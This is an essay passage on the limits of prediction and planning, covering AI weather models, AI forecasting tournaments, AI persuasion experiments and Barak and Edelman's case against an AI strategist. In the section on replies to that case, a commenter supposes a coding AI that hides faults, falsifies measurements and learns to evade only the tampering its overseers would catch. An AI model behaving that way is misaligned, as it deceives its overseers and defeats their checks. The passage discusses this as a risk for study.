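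Vonich and Hakim's follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), makes the 30-day result harder to interpret. They left the starting conditions alone and adjusted GraphCast itself, using the weather that actually followed. The table gives the average reduction in error over ten days for 36 starting dates.

| What they adjusted | Reduction in error |
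|---|---|
| Starting conditions only | 79% |
| Model only | 76% |
| Both | 80% |
| Model, with a separate correction for each day | 87% |

Either adjustment can produce nearly all of the improvement, so a good fit doesn't show which source of error was responsible. When Vonich and Hakim accepted changes to the starting conditions only if they also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast, those changes alone reduced GraphCast's error by 31% instead of 79%. They now say they are less certain that the 30-day result is evidence of a longer limit on predicting the atmosphere, and ask where meaningful agreement ends and overfitting (matching the details of one case) begins.

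The other difficulty is that AI models can underestimate how fast very small errors grow. Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, started Pangu-Weather and ICON from states that differed by a thousandth of today's uncertainty. In ICON, the differences grew rapidly within hours. In Pangu-Weather, they grew about as slowly as large errors do, and after three days their spread, measured as a squared quantity, was 100,000 times smaller than in ICON. If Pangu-Weather were right, better measurements could extend forecasts indefinitely. With errors of today's size, the two models broadly agreed.

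By 2026 Selz and Craig had tested six AI models, including GraphCast, GenCast and Aurora, and none consistently reproduced how tiny errors grow. Some showed fast early growth, but it came from numerical noise instead of storms, and in two models it disappeared when they ran on a different kind of processor. Selz and Craig blame the training data. The best estimates of past weather contain errors about a thousand times larger than the differences in the test, so the models had no examples of how tiny errors behave.

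Vonich and Hakim showed that GraphCast can follow the real weather for a month if its starting conditions are adjusted in hindsight, but Selz and Craig showed that it lacks the process that is supposed to make this impossible. GraphCast's success therefore cannot settle whether the real atmosphere has a two-week limit. Vonich and Hakim reasonably answer that the forecasts matched real weather, not just another run of the model, so small-scale errors may affect large weather systems less than most researchers think. But the adjustments could also have compensated for disturbances that GraphCast does not represent.

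The evidence for a two-week limit also has the weakness of coming from models, since nobody can run the atmosphere twice. The most detailed ICON simulation covered only three days from a single date. Two weeks is still the better-supported estimate, because those models at least represent the process in question. Overturning it would require skilful month-long forecasts of daily weather, made before the outcome is known.

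In the ten-year business contest, a machine that forecast daily weather four days further ahead than its rivals could make money in energy or farming, but it could not plan at the start around a particular storm in the third year.

### Joining chaos to incompleteness

Ganguly argues that an agent cannot always verify its own prediction horizon. His argument combines chaos theory with Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that under any consistent set of rules for arithmetic, some statements can be neither proved nor disproved. He claims no new result in either field.

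Ganguly defines that horizon as the longest time for which the agent's forecasts stay within tolerance from every possible starting state. To find it, the agent would have to verify a statement about all those states and times. Ganguly relates this to the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will stop, and which no general method can solve. He adds that a consistent reasoner cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot fully guarantee its own forecasts.

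The link adds little to either limit. The argument hardly depends on chaos, because no general method can decide whether two arbitrary programs will always agree, whether or not they are chaotic. And the prediction horizon of a particular chaotic system can be easy to find, as the doubling example shows.

Ganguly suggests that language models' drift off course in long chains of reasoning may be another case of a finite prediction horizon, though he calls this illustrative, not empirical. The comparison is weak because a reasoner can check intermediate steps and go back, while nothing corrects the growing error in a chaotic system. Ganguly's stronger conclusion, that long reasoning inevitably degrades however capable the system is, does not follow from the proof.

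Forecasters can also find out, without a proof, how far ahead their forecasts can be trusted. Weather services do this by comparing thousands of old forecasts with the weather that followed.

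## Check how far ahead human affairs can be predicted

Nobody has equations for elections, wars or markets like those physicists have for the atmosphere, so we can't calculate how far ahead they can be predicted. The evidence comes from the forecasting records of people and programs. Interpreting those records requires separating a forecaster's own mistakes from the uncertainty anyone with the same information would face.

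### Avoidable and irreducible error

Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

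Let p be the probability of an event given the available information, and q the probability that the forecaster states. The expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term (q − p)² is the forecaster's own error, which is zero when q equals p, and p(1 − p) is the irreducible error. If every event has p = 0.9, a forecaster who always says 70% can expect a score of 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13. Perfect reasoning would reduce this to 0.09, and no forecaster with the same information could do better in the long run.

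Only better information can lower that floor. The firm that gives its rival a 10% chance of launching a product has the same floor, 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09. If it learns whether the rival is hiring heavily, the probability becomes 31% in the 26% of cases with heavy hiring and 2.7% in the rest. The average floor falls to

0.26 × 0.31 × 0.69 + 0.74 × 0.027 × 0.973 ≈ 0.075.

In practice, nobody can observe p. Someone who says 70% about events that were certain to happen scores 0.09, the same as a perfect reasoner facing events with p = 0.9. Researchers cannot tell from a score alone how much room for improvement is left, so they have to look for indirect signs, such as whether very different methods all stop improving at about the same point.

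### Family lives and online posts

The Fragile Families Challenge tested for that sign on a large scale. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes how 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes, including school grades, material hardship and eviction, for families with a 15-year-old child. The teams had 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and the age of nine. They also had the outcomes for half of the families, and the organisers scored their predictions on families whose outcomes the teams had not seen.

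The measure of accuracy was

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error from always predicting the average),

so 0 is no better than predicting the average for every family and 1 is perfect. The best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 makes the typical error only about 11% smaller than predicting the average does, and an R² of 0.05 makes it less than 3% smaller. A simple model with four variables did almost as well as the best entries and better than many others. It used the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the birth, plus an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it.

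The teams used a wide range of methods, yet their predictions were closer to each other than to the truth, and the size of the error depended much more on the family than on the method. Both results would be expected if the teams were close to the irreducible error. But all the methods could also have missed the same patterns because they had too few examples. The teams had only about 2,100 families to learn from, and six times as many variables as families.

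In a 2024 follow-up, Ian Lundberg, Matthew Salganik and colleagues used long interviews with 40 of the families to study why the predictions failed. They separated irreducible error from learning error, which arises when a model has too little data to find the patterns. They traced irreducible error to events after the data were collected, facts the survey never asked about, and facts it measured imprecisely. They concluded that researchers should expect many life outcomes to be unpredictable, even with complex algorithms and large datasets. But a different survey could reduce some of this error, so the limit found in the challenge applies to its dataset, and someone who knew more about a family might predict better. Salganik and colleagues also warn that predictability probably varies with the outcome, the data and the time span.

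In 2016 Travis Martin, Jake Hofman and colleagues tried to predict how widely posts would spread on Twitter. They had detailed data on the users, the content and the users' past success, but their best models explained less than half of the variation in spread. They then simulated posts spreading through a similar network, where they knew everything about the process. Much better predictions were possible in theory, but only if all the posts were alike and the forecaster knew the system perfectly. Slight differences in quality between posts, or slight uncertainty about that quality, considerably lowered the best possible accuracy.

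These results depend partly on the baseline. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* makes this point about a study of box-office forecasts. The simple model in that study already included how many screens would show each film and how often people had searched for it. Those two inputs separate an obscure independent film from a blockbuster, so even a very good forecaster could add only a little. The essay concludes that nobody should expect miracles from better forecasting, but that ordinary gains remain possible. The four-variable model of family life is similar, because much of what anyone can predict about a child at 15 can be predicted from the child's situation at nine.

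### Months, years and decades

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 28,000 forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics over roughly two decades, and published the results in 2005. He later wrote that accuracy had declined towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead.

Tetlock and Barbara Mellers then ran the Good Judgment Project, which competed in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency began in 2011. They called their most accurate volunteers superforecasters. A 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues, described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, measured how well people could tell events that would happen from events that would not. Superforecasters did this as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. Ordinary forecasters were therefore well short of the limit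 of predictability at 60 days, although the study does not show how far short the superforecasters were.

There is little evidence about longer periods. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers forecasts that superforecasters and subject experts made in 2022 on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate. A ten-year strategy would need forecasts that reach much further ahead than three years.

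In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy looked for past forecasts of ten years or more and learned little from them, because many were too vague to score, few came with probabilities, and most had no simple baseline for comparison. There is therefore very little evidence for confident claims about how accurate ten-year forecasts are, whether people or machines make them, and that includes the claim that they fail.

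### AI forecasters on ForecastBench

Programs built on language models have recently caught up with good human forecasters over periods of weeks and months. *AI forecasting in 2026* treats some earlier claims that AI had beaten superforecasters as unreliable, because the tests used events that had already happened and information about the outcomes can leak into such tests. ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, avoids this by asking only about events whose outcomes are still unknown. *ForecastBench* (2024), the paper that introduced the test, found that the best language models did worse than superforecasters.

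Epoch AI describes two types of question in the test. Market questions come from prediction platforms, where people bet on or estimate the chance of an event. A program generates dataset questions from databases of share prices, economic statistics and similar data. ForecastBench reports results on the Brier Index, a version of the Brier score on which always guessing 50–50 scores 50% and perfect foresight scores 100%. According to Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range* (2026), the superforecasters' median forecast led overall on 6 July 2026, with 69.3%. The remaining 30.7 points overstate the room for improvement, because perfect foresight is not a realistic ceiling.

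The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from later that month, reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large about 41% of the time. The p-values for the other systems were between 0.14 and 0.16. These results do not rule out a difference in accuracy. Cassi's system was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. In preliminary results on dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters.

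The superforecasters in this comparison last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024, and the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with programs that answered different questions two years later. It plans a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone in 2024 and seldom updated their forecasts, although teams and frequent updates are central to their usual method. This is a fair criticism of the test, though Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result. *Not So Fast* also argues that some market questions are easy to answer from records, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July so far. Another complaint is that AI systems may simply copy market prices. In earlier results, forecasts by the language model GPT-4.5 correlated at 0.994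 with the prices it was shown.

Dominus (2026) examined that problem in *The copier line*, using results up to 11 August. Of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, 442 did worse on market questions than the market price they had been given. After a correction for the number of tests, none clearly beat the price, and Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. A program that only repeated the price would therefore do about as well as the superforecasters. Market prices may already be nearly as accurate as forecasts on these questions can be. But a correction for 527 tests could also hide a small, real advantage.

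Good Judgment's example of human judgement provides little evidence by itself. It cites a Financial Times test on US interest rates, in which an AI system only matched the market. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the AI system at one point put it below 90%. The cut happened, but on a single decision, forecasts of 100% and 90% differ by only 0.01 on the Brier score. The argument therefore depends on superforecasters' wider record of beating the market.

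### AI forecasters in live tournaments

The forecasting platform Metaculus provides a more direct comparison, because people and programs answer the same questions during the same period. For its spring 2026 tournament, it combined the forecasts of ten professional forecasters, usually by taking the median, and compared the result with the combined forecasts of the ten best programs on 99 questions, all of which resolved between January and May. A typical question asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of the year. The table shows the programs' average score against the professionals in five tournaments. Zero means equal accuracy, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

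| Tournament | Programs' score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

The programs made no clear progress for a year and then closed most of the gap. In 2026 the professionals still did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the programs' wins were by larger margins. Nine of the ten professionals finished above every program. The programs did better than the professionals on questions that asked for a number and worse on multiple-choice questions, but there were too few of either kind to support a firm conclusion.

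On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hindustan Times reports that other AI systems came second and fifth in a field of hundreds. The questions spanned about four months and covered the price of oil, restrictions on data centres and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. The winner's developer says he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the system.

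The human entrants may not have been the best in the world. The cup also gave the most points to forecasts that were closest to the truth for longest, which probably favours programs that can check the news continually. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compares such placings to exhibition results. He nevertheless thinks AI systems are now close to skilled human forecasters, which he doubted a year earlier.

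He attributes their advantage mainly to research. A program can do in half an hour the reading and analysis that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results published in Amharic. Anyone could have read those documents, so in principle they did not lower the irreducible error, but a person with one hour and no Amharic would not have had the information. A machine could therefore forecast much better than people when time is limited, but only slightly better when both have a month to work.

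A long-term plan requires several things that these tournaments do not test. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes experiments from about a year earlier in which AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. The experts it cites expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters.

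A planner also needs to know what an action would cause, which is even harder. Suppose firms that cut prices usually lose market share over the next year. The cuts might cause the loss, or firms might cut prices when they are already in trouble. A program could accurately forecast market share for firms that cut prices and still give bad advice about whether to cut prices.

No one has yet had time to test competent AI forecasters over several years. A forecaster at Mantic, another AI company, told Hindustan Times that he thinks human judgement still has an edge when forecasting that far ahead. AI's success over four months is weak evidence for or against its success with a ten-year strategy.

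### The conjecture that people are near the limit

In *AI as normal technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that irreducible error is high in some important fields and that people are already close to the limit. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people in two such fields. One was forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the people worked in teams with simple automated tools. The other was persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

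In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, they later apply the thesis to all kinds of AI, so a success by any system would count against it, even one that isn't a language model. One critic argues in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that the predictions about forecasting and persuasion are among those that have been proved wrong or soon will be.

For forecasting, it is too early for that verdict. ForecastBench suggests that AI now matches superforecasters who mostly worked alone in 2024. The Metaculus professionals' combined forecasts scored slightly better than the programs' forecasts, and the Metaculus Cup was open to anyone. None of these results shows AI meaningfully ahead of a trained team with tools. Professional forecasters also use AI, so their forecasts will keep improving.

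The conjecture's explanation is more doubtful than its prediction. AI systems went from far behind the professionals to roughly level in about a year, and the results don't show that they have stopped improving. If they stayed level with the best people for several years while getting much better at other work, that would be good evidence of a floor. AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* predicts something similar, with AI becoming vastly superhuman at most tasks but forecasting as an exception. On that view, even a correct conjecture about forecasting would not establish a general limit on AI.

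### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that AI can outperform trained people at persuasion. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated a policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with a person or an AI system that was trying to win their support for it. The researchers did not tell them which it was. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders shifted ratings on average, compared with a conversation about something non-political, and how much further AI shifted them.

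| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. During coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI system that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their conversations. The improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, and no individual persuader had an estimated effect above the AI average.

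AI's lead over the coached debaters appears to come from its speed and the length of its messages. Debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half, while AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to messages of human length and speed, its lead disappeared, and the number of checkable factual claims in its conversations fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, more claims went with more persuasion, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

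This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people were close to the limit. The best human group was at least four points below what was possible, and much of the shortfall came from how fast people can write. But the conjecture is about persuading people to act against their own interests, and changing someone's opinion of a policy isn't an example of that.

The fourth experiment came somewhat closer to testing the narrow prediction, because it asked people to give away money. Each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7. The canvassers' firm had spent seven years raising money for the same charity. But people may be glad to have made a small gift to a well-known charity, so the result shows little about whether AI could talk someone into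 a ruinous investment. The narrow prediction therefore remains untested, while a broader claim that AI cannot beat trained people at persuasion is false for text conversations between strangers.

Most of the effect on opinions also faded. In a follow-up in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, AI's effect among those who responded had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable, and the effect on donations had disappeared for both AI and human persuaders. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would make the change last.

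In the ten-year business contest, the human firm could use AI to write to its customers and investors, so both sides could have any advantage that comes from writing more and faster. The experiments did not test people with such help, because the researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human persuaders' messages.

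## Ask whether the plan needs long prediction at all

Nobody can forecast a business in any detail ten years ahead. In 2022, Barak and Edelman argued for a careful version of the conclusion that no planner could therefore beat another by much over that period. They expect AI to succeed in software engineering and hacking, so success there would not refute them. Their argument depends on inferring limits on planning from limits on prediction.

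### The case against an AI strategist

Barak and Edelman separate short-term goals from long-term ones, mainly by how soon someone can check the result. Designing a bridge is a short-term goal in this sense, because other engineers can test the design before anyone builds it. A chief executive who sets a company's strategy has a long-term goal, because nobody can judge the strategy with confidence until the company has carried it out.

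People will have AI systems that are very good at short-term work. The contest that matters is therefore between people with those systems and an AI that pursues long-term goals of its own. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The further ahead a forecast looks, the more of the outcome is uncertain for everyone. Beyond some point, the most sophisticated forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb.
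2. Long-term strategy depends on such forecasts, so extra intelligence is worth less as the horizon grows.
3. AI will therefore have its largest advantage in short-term work, and human leaders can use it for that work.
4. An AI strategist would gain little over a human strategist with AI engineers and advisers.

Barak and Edelman illustrate the last step with two ways of using AI to run a company. An AI adviser proposes individual decisions and explains each in terms people can check, such as selling a product at a loss to gain market share. An AI chief executive chooses a whole strategy, which might have no justification shorter than an enormous tree of moves and replies. The company would benefit only if it followed the strategy to the end, so the board would have to trust the system blindly. Barak and Edelman see little or no evidence that such strategies work in a world with so many unpredictable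 people, and they doubt boards would accept them.

Two further claims support the idea that people could get most of AI's benefits without handing over strategy. First, checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. For example, undergraduates can learn quantum mechanics, which took thousands of years to discover. Second, training on short tasks need not produce long-term goals. A language model learns to predict the next word, and if it wrote "blah" ten times in a row, the next "blah" would be very easy to predict. A model that aimed to maximize its total score would make a few bad predictions at the start to get an endless run of good ones. GPT-3, the leading language model when Barak and Edelman were writing, didn't do this.

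They claim that AI would have no competitive advantage in carrying out long-term plans, not that it could not carry them out. They do not claim to have proved any of this.

### What the Swedish scores can show

Barak and Edelman argue that long-term decisions need less raw intelligence, and they cite as evidence a study by Dal Bó and colleagues of Swedish men who took the army's entrance tests. The table gives some of the average cognitive scores and earnings that Barak and Edelman quote.

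| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings, thousand kronor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |

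Doctors score higher on cognitive tests than the chief executives of large firms, who earn three times as much. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores, about three standard deviations above the mean.

But these data could not have shown that. The army's scale runs from 1 to 9, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, so even a group made up entirely of top scorers would be only two standard deviations above the mean, not three.

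An average of 0.85 is also compatible with cognitive skill being useful. Suppose boards choose leaders who are three standard deviations above the mean in overall suitability, which depends on many traits. If cognitive skill correlated with suitability at r, the leaders' average cognitive score would be about 3r standard deviations above the mean. Setting 3r equal to 0.85 gives r ≈ 0.28. Each extra standard deviation of cognitive skill would then add 0.28 standard deviations of suitability, a modest benefit. Scores in the table also rise with firm size, which hints at such a benefit.

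The more serious problem is that the scores compare occupations, while measuring the value of intelligence to a strategist would require comparing the results of similar firms whose leaders had different scores. Even that comparison would cover only the human range, and a machine might be far outside it. When a critic made several of these points, Edelman agreed that the evidence on chief executives might be the weakest in the essay. He added that even if smarter executives did better, help from AI might fully substitute for the extra intelligence.

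### Replies to the argument

One critic said the appeal to chaos misused the theory. Chaotic systems lose all trace of their starting state when they settle into a fixed long-run pattern, as the weather roughly does. Wealth and technology have kept growing for centuries and are far from settling into such a pattern, so an early advantage in either could last. Barak answered that a simple rule usually captures the predictable part of such trends, that the rest is noise in the long run, and that complicated rules are more sensitive to noise. The critic replied that processes in the world run at many speeds, so a planner can start with the slow ones, such as the spread of a technology, and work back to what it should do this month.

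That exchange doesn't settle how much of a slow trend is obvious to everyone. If any competent executive can see the trend, a machine that also detects it has little advantage.

A reader of Barak and Edelman raised a different objection, that an AI needs only one long-term strategy that beats people, while the essay has to rule out all of them. The logic is correct, but it does not make such a strategy likely. Another reader objected that scientists also plan for the long term, citing Richard Hamilton's programme for proving the Poincaré conjecture, a problem in geometry. It was not obvious that the programme would succeed until Grigori Perelman completed the proof.

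The longest dispute was over whether people could rely on short-term AI. A commenter on the forum copy of Barak and Edelman's essay imagined a system that writes software and is rewarded for good results in the first hour after release. It might learn in training to hide faults or falsify the measurements. If its owners punished tampering they discovered months later, the system might learn to avoid only tampering they would eventually discover, which would give it a long-term goal even though its work was short-term.

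Barak replied that companies would use separate systems to write code and to look for faults in it, and would judge each change by a simple measure such as how fast a website responds. The commenter agreed that they probably would, but compared the human supervisors to people with no technical training trying to oversee Amazon's senior engineers. How well the human side can do in the ten-year contest is therefore limited by how well it can check its own advisers.

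### Plans that respond to events

The argument's second step assumes that a long plan needs long forecasts. This is true if the plan is open-loop, meaning that every action is fixed in advance. If the planner can correct course along the way, as in a closed-loop plan, they need to predict only far enough ahead to choose the next correction.

A simple model shows how large the difference can be. Let x be a system's distance from its target, and let

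x′ = ax + u,

where x′ is the distance one step later, a is the factor by which the system multiplies errors, and u is the controller's correction. With a = 2, an error of one millimetre grows to more than a kilometre in 20 steps if nobody corrects it. Now suppose that the controller measures x at every step, is never wrong by more than half a millimetre, and sets u to minus twice the measurement. The distance then never exceeds one millimetre, however long the system runs. A forecaster with the same instrument and no means of correction would be wrong by up to a metre after 11 steps.

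*Complexity no Bar to AI* attributes the general idea to the mathematician John von Neumann, who reportedly hoped to predict stable processes and control unstable ones. He was talking about the weather, which nobody has learned to control. Feedback works only if the controller can act early enough and with enough force.

Both conditions can fail in the model. Suppose a is still 2 but no correction can be larger than 1. From x = 0.9, a full correction brings the system to 0.8, and it can recover. From x = 1.1, full corrections at every step still leave it at 1.2, then 1.4, then 1.8, and no later action can bring it back. Delay can also make a problem much harder to correct. If a firm's losses on a failing product doubled every quarter, noticing the problem after two years instead of one quarter would make them 128 times larger.

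A long-term planner needs forecasts mainly for decisions it cannot correct later, such as building a factory or selling a patent, and for those where the first sign of trouble comes too late to act on. For everything else, it can do well by keeping cash in reserve and watching closely for problems.

This weakens the inference that what can't be predicted can't be planned for, but it helps human planners as much as machines. Barak's advice to move forward in steps that each bring a measurable gain is a closed-loop plan, and a human firm with AI analysts could follow it. The AI firm's remaining advantage would be how fast it could respond. The human firm would correct course later than the AI firm if people had to approve every change, and letting AI systems make the urgent changes would hand them part of the strategy.

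### How much a controller has to observe

Control engineers have worked out exactly how much information a controller needs in this model. Suppose the controller knows that x lies somewhere in an interval of width L. One step later, the interval is |a| times as wide. A message of R bits can distinguish 2^R equal parts of it, so the controller's uncertainty becomes

|a| · L / 2^R.

If 2^R is less than |a|, the controller's uncertainty about x grows at every step, and it eventually loses track of x. The data-rate theorem, which several researchers proved in different forms around 2000, states that when |a| is above 1, the controller needs more than log₂|a| bits per step. With suitable encoding, any higher rate is enough. If an error doubles at each step, the controller therefore needs just over one bit per step.

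The controller can keep the interval narrower when it receives more bits per step above the minimum. Suppose small disturbances add d to the interval's width at every step. With a = 2 and two bits per step, the width settles at 2d. With an average of 1.1 bits per step, it settles at about 15d, and with exactly one bit it grows without limit.

The required information rate is low even for very chaotic systems. In the simplified pinball game, where uncertainty grows about fivefold per bounce, a player who could nudge the ball accurately in mid-flight would need only about 2.3 bits per bounce to keep it on course. But in a business, many quantities can run out of control at once, and the controller needs enough bits for all of them. The controller also has to find out which measurements matter, whereas the theorem assumes it already knows the equation.

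In 2000, Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved a more general limit on what observation can add to control. Let X be the state of a system and C the controller's choice of action. Then

entropy removed with observation ≤ most entropy removable without observation + I(X;C).

The last term is the mutual information, the number of bits that the choice of action carries about the state. So each bit the controller observes and uses can remove at most one extra bit of uncertainty about the system's final state.

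Suppose a switch is equally likely to be on or off, and the controller has to turn it off but can only flip it or leave it alone. Without a sensor, the controller can't reduce the one bit of uncertainty. A sensor that is right 90% of the time provides 0.53 bits of information. If the controller flips the switch whenever the sensor reads "on", the switch ends up off 90% of the time, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The controller has removed the full 0.53 bits that the limit allows, and a more intelligent controller with the same sensor could not remove more.

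If the controller also had a reset button that always turned the switch off, it would not need the sensor. Similarly, a firm that signs a ten-year contract for electricity at a fixed price removes its uncertainty about the price it will pay without having to forecast it.

The limit applies equally to people and machines, so the AI firm can gain only by observing more or by using more of what it observes. The gain from using more could be large, since nobody expects executives to use every relevant bit in their own company's records. But entropy treats all uncertainty the same, so a planner cannot use the formula to work out which bits are worth money.

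### When a longer plan is a worse plan

Planners usually work with a model learned from limited data. Nan Jiang, Alex Kulesza, Satinder Singh and Richard Lewis showed in 2015 that such a planner can often do better by planning less far ahead, even if its final score depends on the distant future. A longer horizon makes more policies worth comparing. With little data, one of them is likely to look best by chance, just as a complicated curve can fit the noise in a small sample.

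They bounded the loss from planning with an imperfect model. Let T be the horizon that counts for the final score, H the shorter horizon that the planner uses, and n the number of times it has observed each action in each state. If no single step can bring a reward of more than 1, the bound has roughly the form

loss ≤ (T − H) + k·H²/√n,

where k depends on the size of the problem. (The horizons here come from discounting, which gives later rewards less weight; discounting by 10% a step corresponds to a horizon of 10.) The first term is the cost of ignoring the distant future. The second is the cost of trusting a flawed model, and it grows with the square of the planning horizon.

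Treating k as fixed, the right-hand side is smallest when

H = √n / (2k).

With k = 5, a planner that has seen every action 10,000 times in every state should look about 10 steps ahead. Looking 20 steps ahead would take four times as much data. These figures come from an upper bound on the loss, so the best horizon in practice may well be longer. In tests on randomly generated problems, Jiang and colleagues also found that the best horizon grew with the amount of data.

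This supports Barak and Edelman's case for modest planning horizons better than chaos does, because it applies even in a perfectly regular world. But it does not put the limit at the human level. A machine that built a more accurate model from the same records, or learned from the histories of thousands of other companies, could usefully plan further ahead than its rivals. How much further depends on whether the market has changed since the data were recorded, because old data are of little use once it has.

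### Whether learning gets harder with the horizon

Barak and Edelman give another reason to doubt that AI will excel at long-term strategy, based on how reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) works. A system has nothing to learn from unless some attempts earn a reward. If the reward comes only after H steps, and any step may lead to a dead end, the chance of reaching it may fall exponentially with H. With a 5% risk at each step, 36% of attempts survive 20 steps, but only about one in 29,000 survives 200.

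A combination lock is the standard example. Suppose each of 20 steps offers two actions, only one of which is right, and the reward comes at the end. A learner that chooses at random succeeds about once in a million attempts. If the lock gives no sign of progress, no method can do much better than trying the combinations one by one.

Now suppose the learner can see its progress and tell when it has reached a dead end. It can then keep the actions that worked and change the one that failed. It makes at most one mistake at each step, so it opens the lock by the 21st attempt. The horizon is the same in both cases, but the second learner gets useful information before the end.

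Ruosong Wang, Simon Du, Lin Yang and Sham Kakade proved a much more general result in 2020. Under certain conditions, the number of attempts needed to find a nearly optimal policy grows only with the logarithm of the horizon. Their method took an impractical amount of computation, but in 2021 Zihan Zhang, Xiangyang Ji and Simon Du found an efficient one. With S states, A actions and K attempts, its average shortfall from the best policy is roughly

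√(SA/K) + S²A/K,

ignoring constants and logarithms, with a maximum total reward of 1. For 100 states and 10 actions, ten million attempts bring the shortfall down to about 2%, and it makes little difference whether each attempt lasts 50 steps or 5,000.

Both results assume that:

- the learner can see which state it is in, and the list of states is short enough to learn about each one;
- the same rules apply at every step;
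- the maximum total reward does not grow with the length of the attempt;
- the learner can start again, and the cost is the number of attempts, not the number of steps.

The visible combination lock meets these conditions, but a longer lock has more states, so it still takes longer to learn. A ten-year business strategy meets hardly any of them. It has far too many states, most states are hidden, the rules change, and there is only one attempt. So the theorems show that a long horizon does not by itself make the training signal fade exponentially, but they don't show that a machine could learn business strategy by trial and error.

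The plan may not need long prediction. A commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay pointed out that language models learn only to predict the next word, yet they gain a reasonable grasp of how events unfold over long periods from the written record, which includes the successes and failures of many companies. Barak and Edelman estimate that a worker reads or hears roughly two million tokens (words or parts of words) a year, while a future model might train on a trillion, or half a million years' worth. Their essay says five million years, apparently a slip. Such a model would have far more second-hand experience than any executive, though the record seldom shows what would have happened if a company had chosen differently.

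### Many small advantages

A planner can also beat its rivals over ten years without a brilliant long-term strategy, by making slightly better decisions many times. If it has a 51% chance of winning each of 10,000 independent decisions with equal stakes, it can expect to win 5,100. The standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.51 × 0.49) ≈ 50, so 5,000 wins is two standard deviations below the expected number, and the planner wins a majority about 98% of the time. With only 101 such decisions, it wins a majority about 58% of the time.

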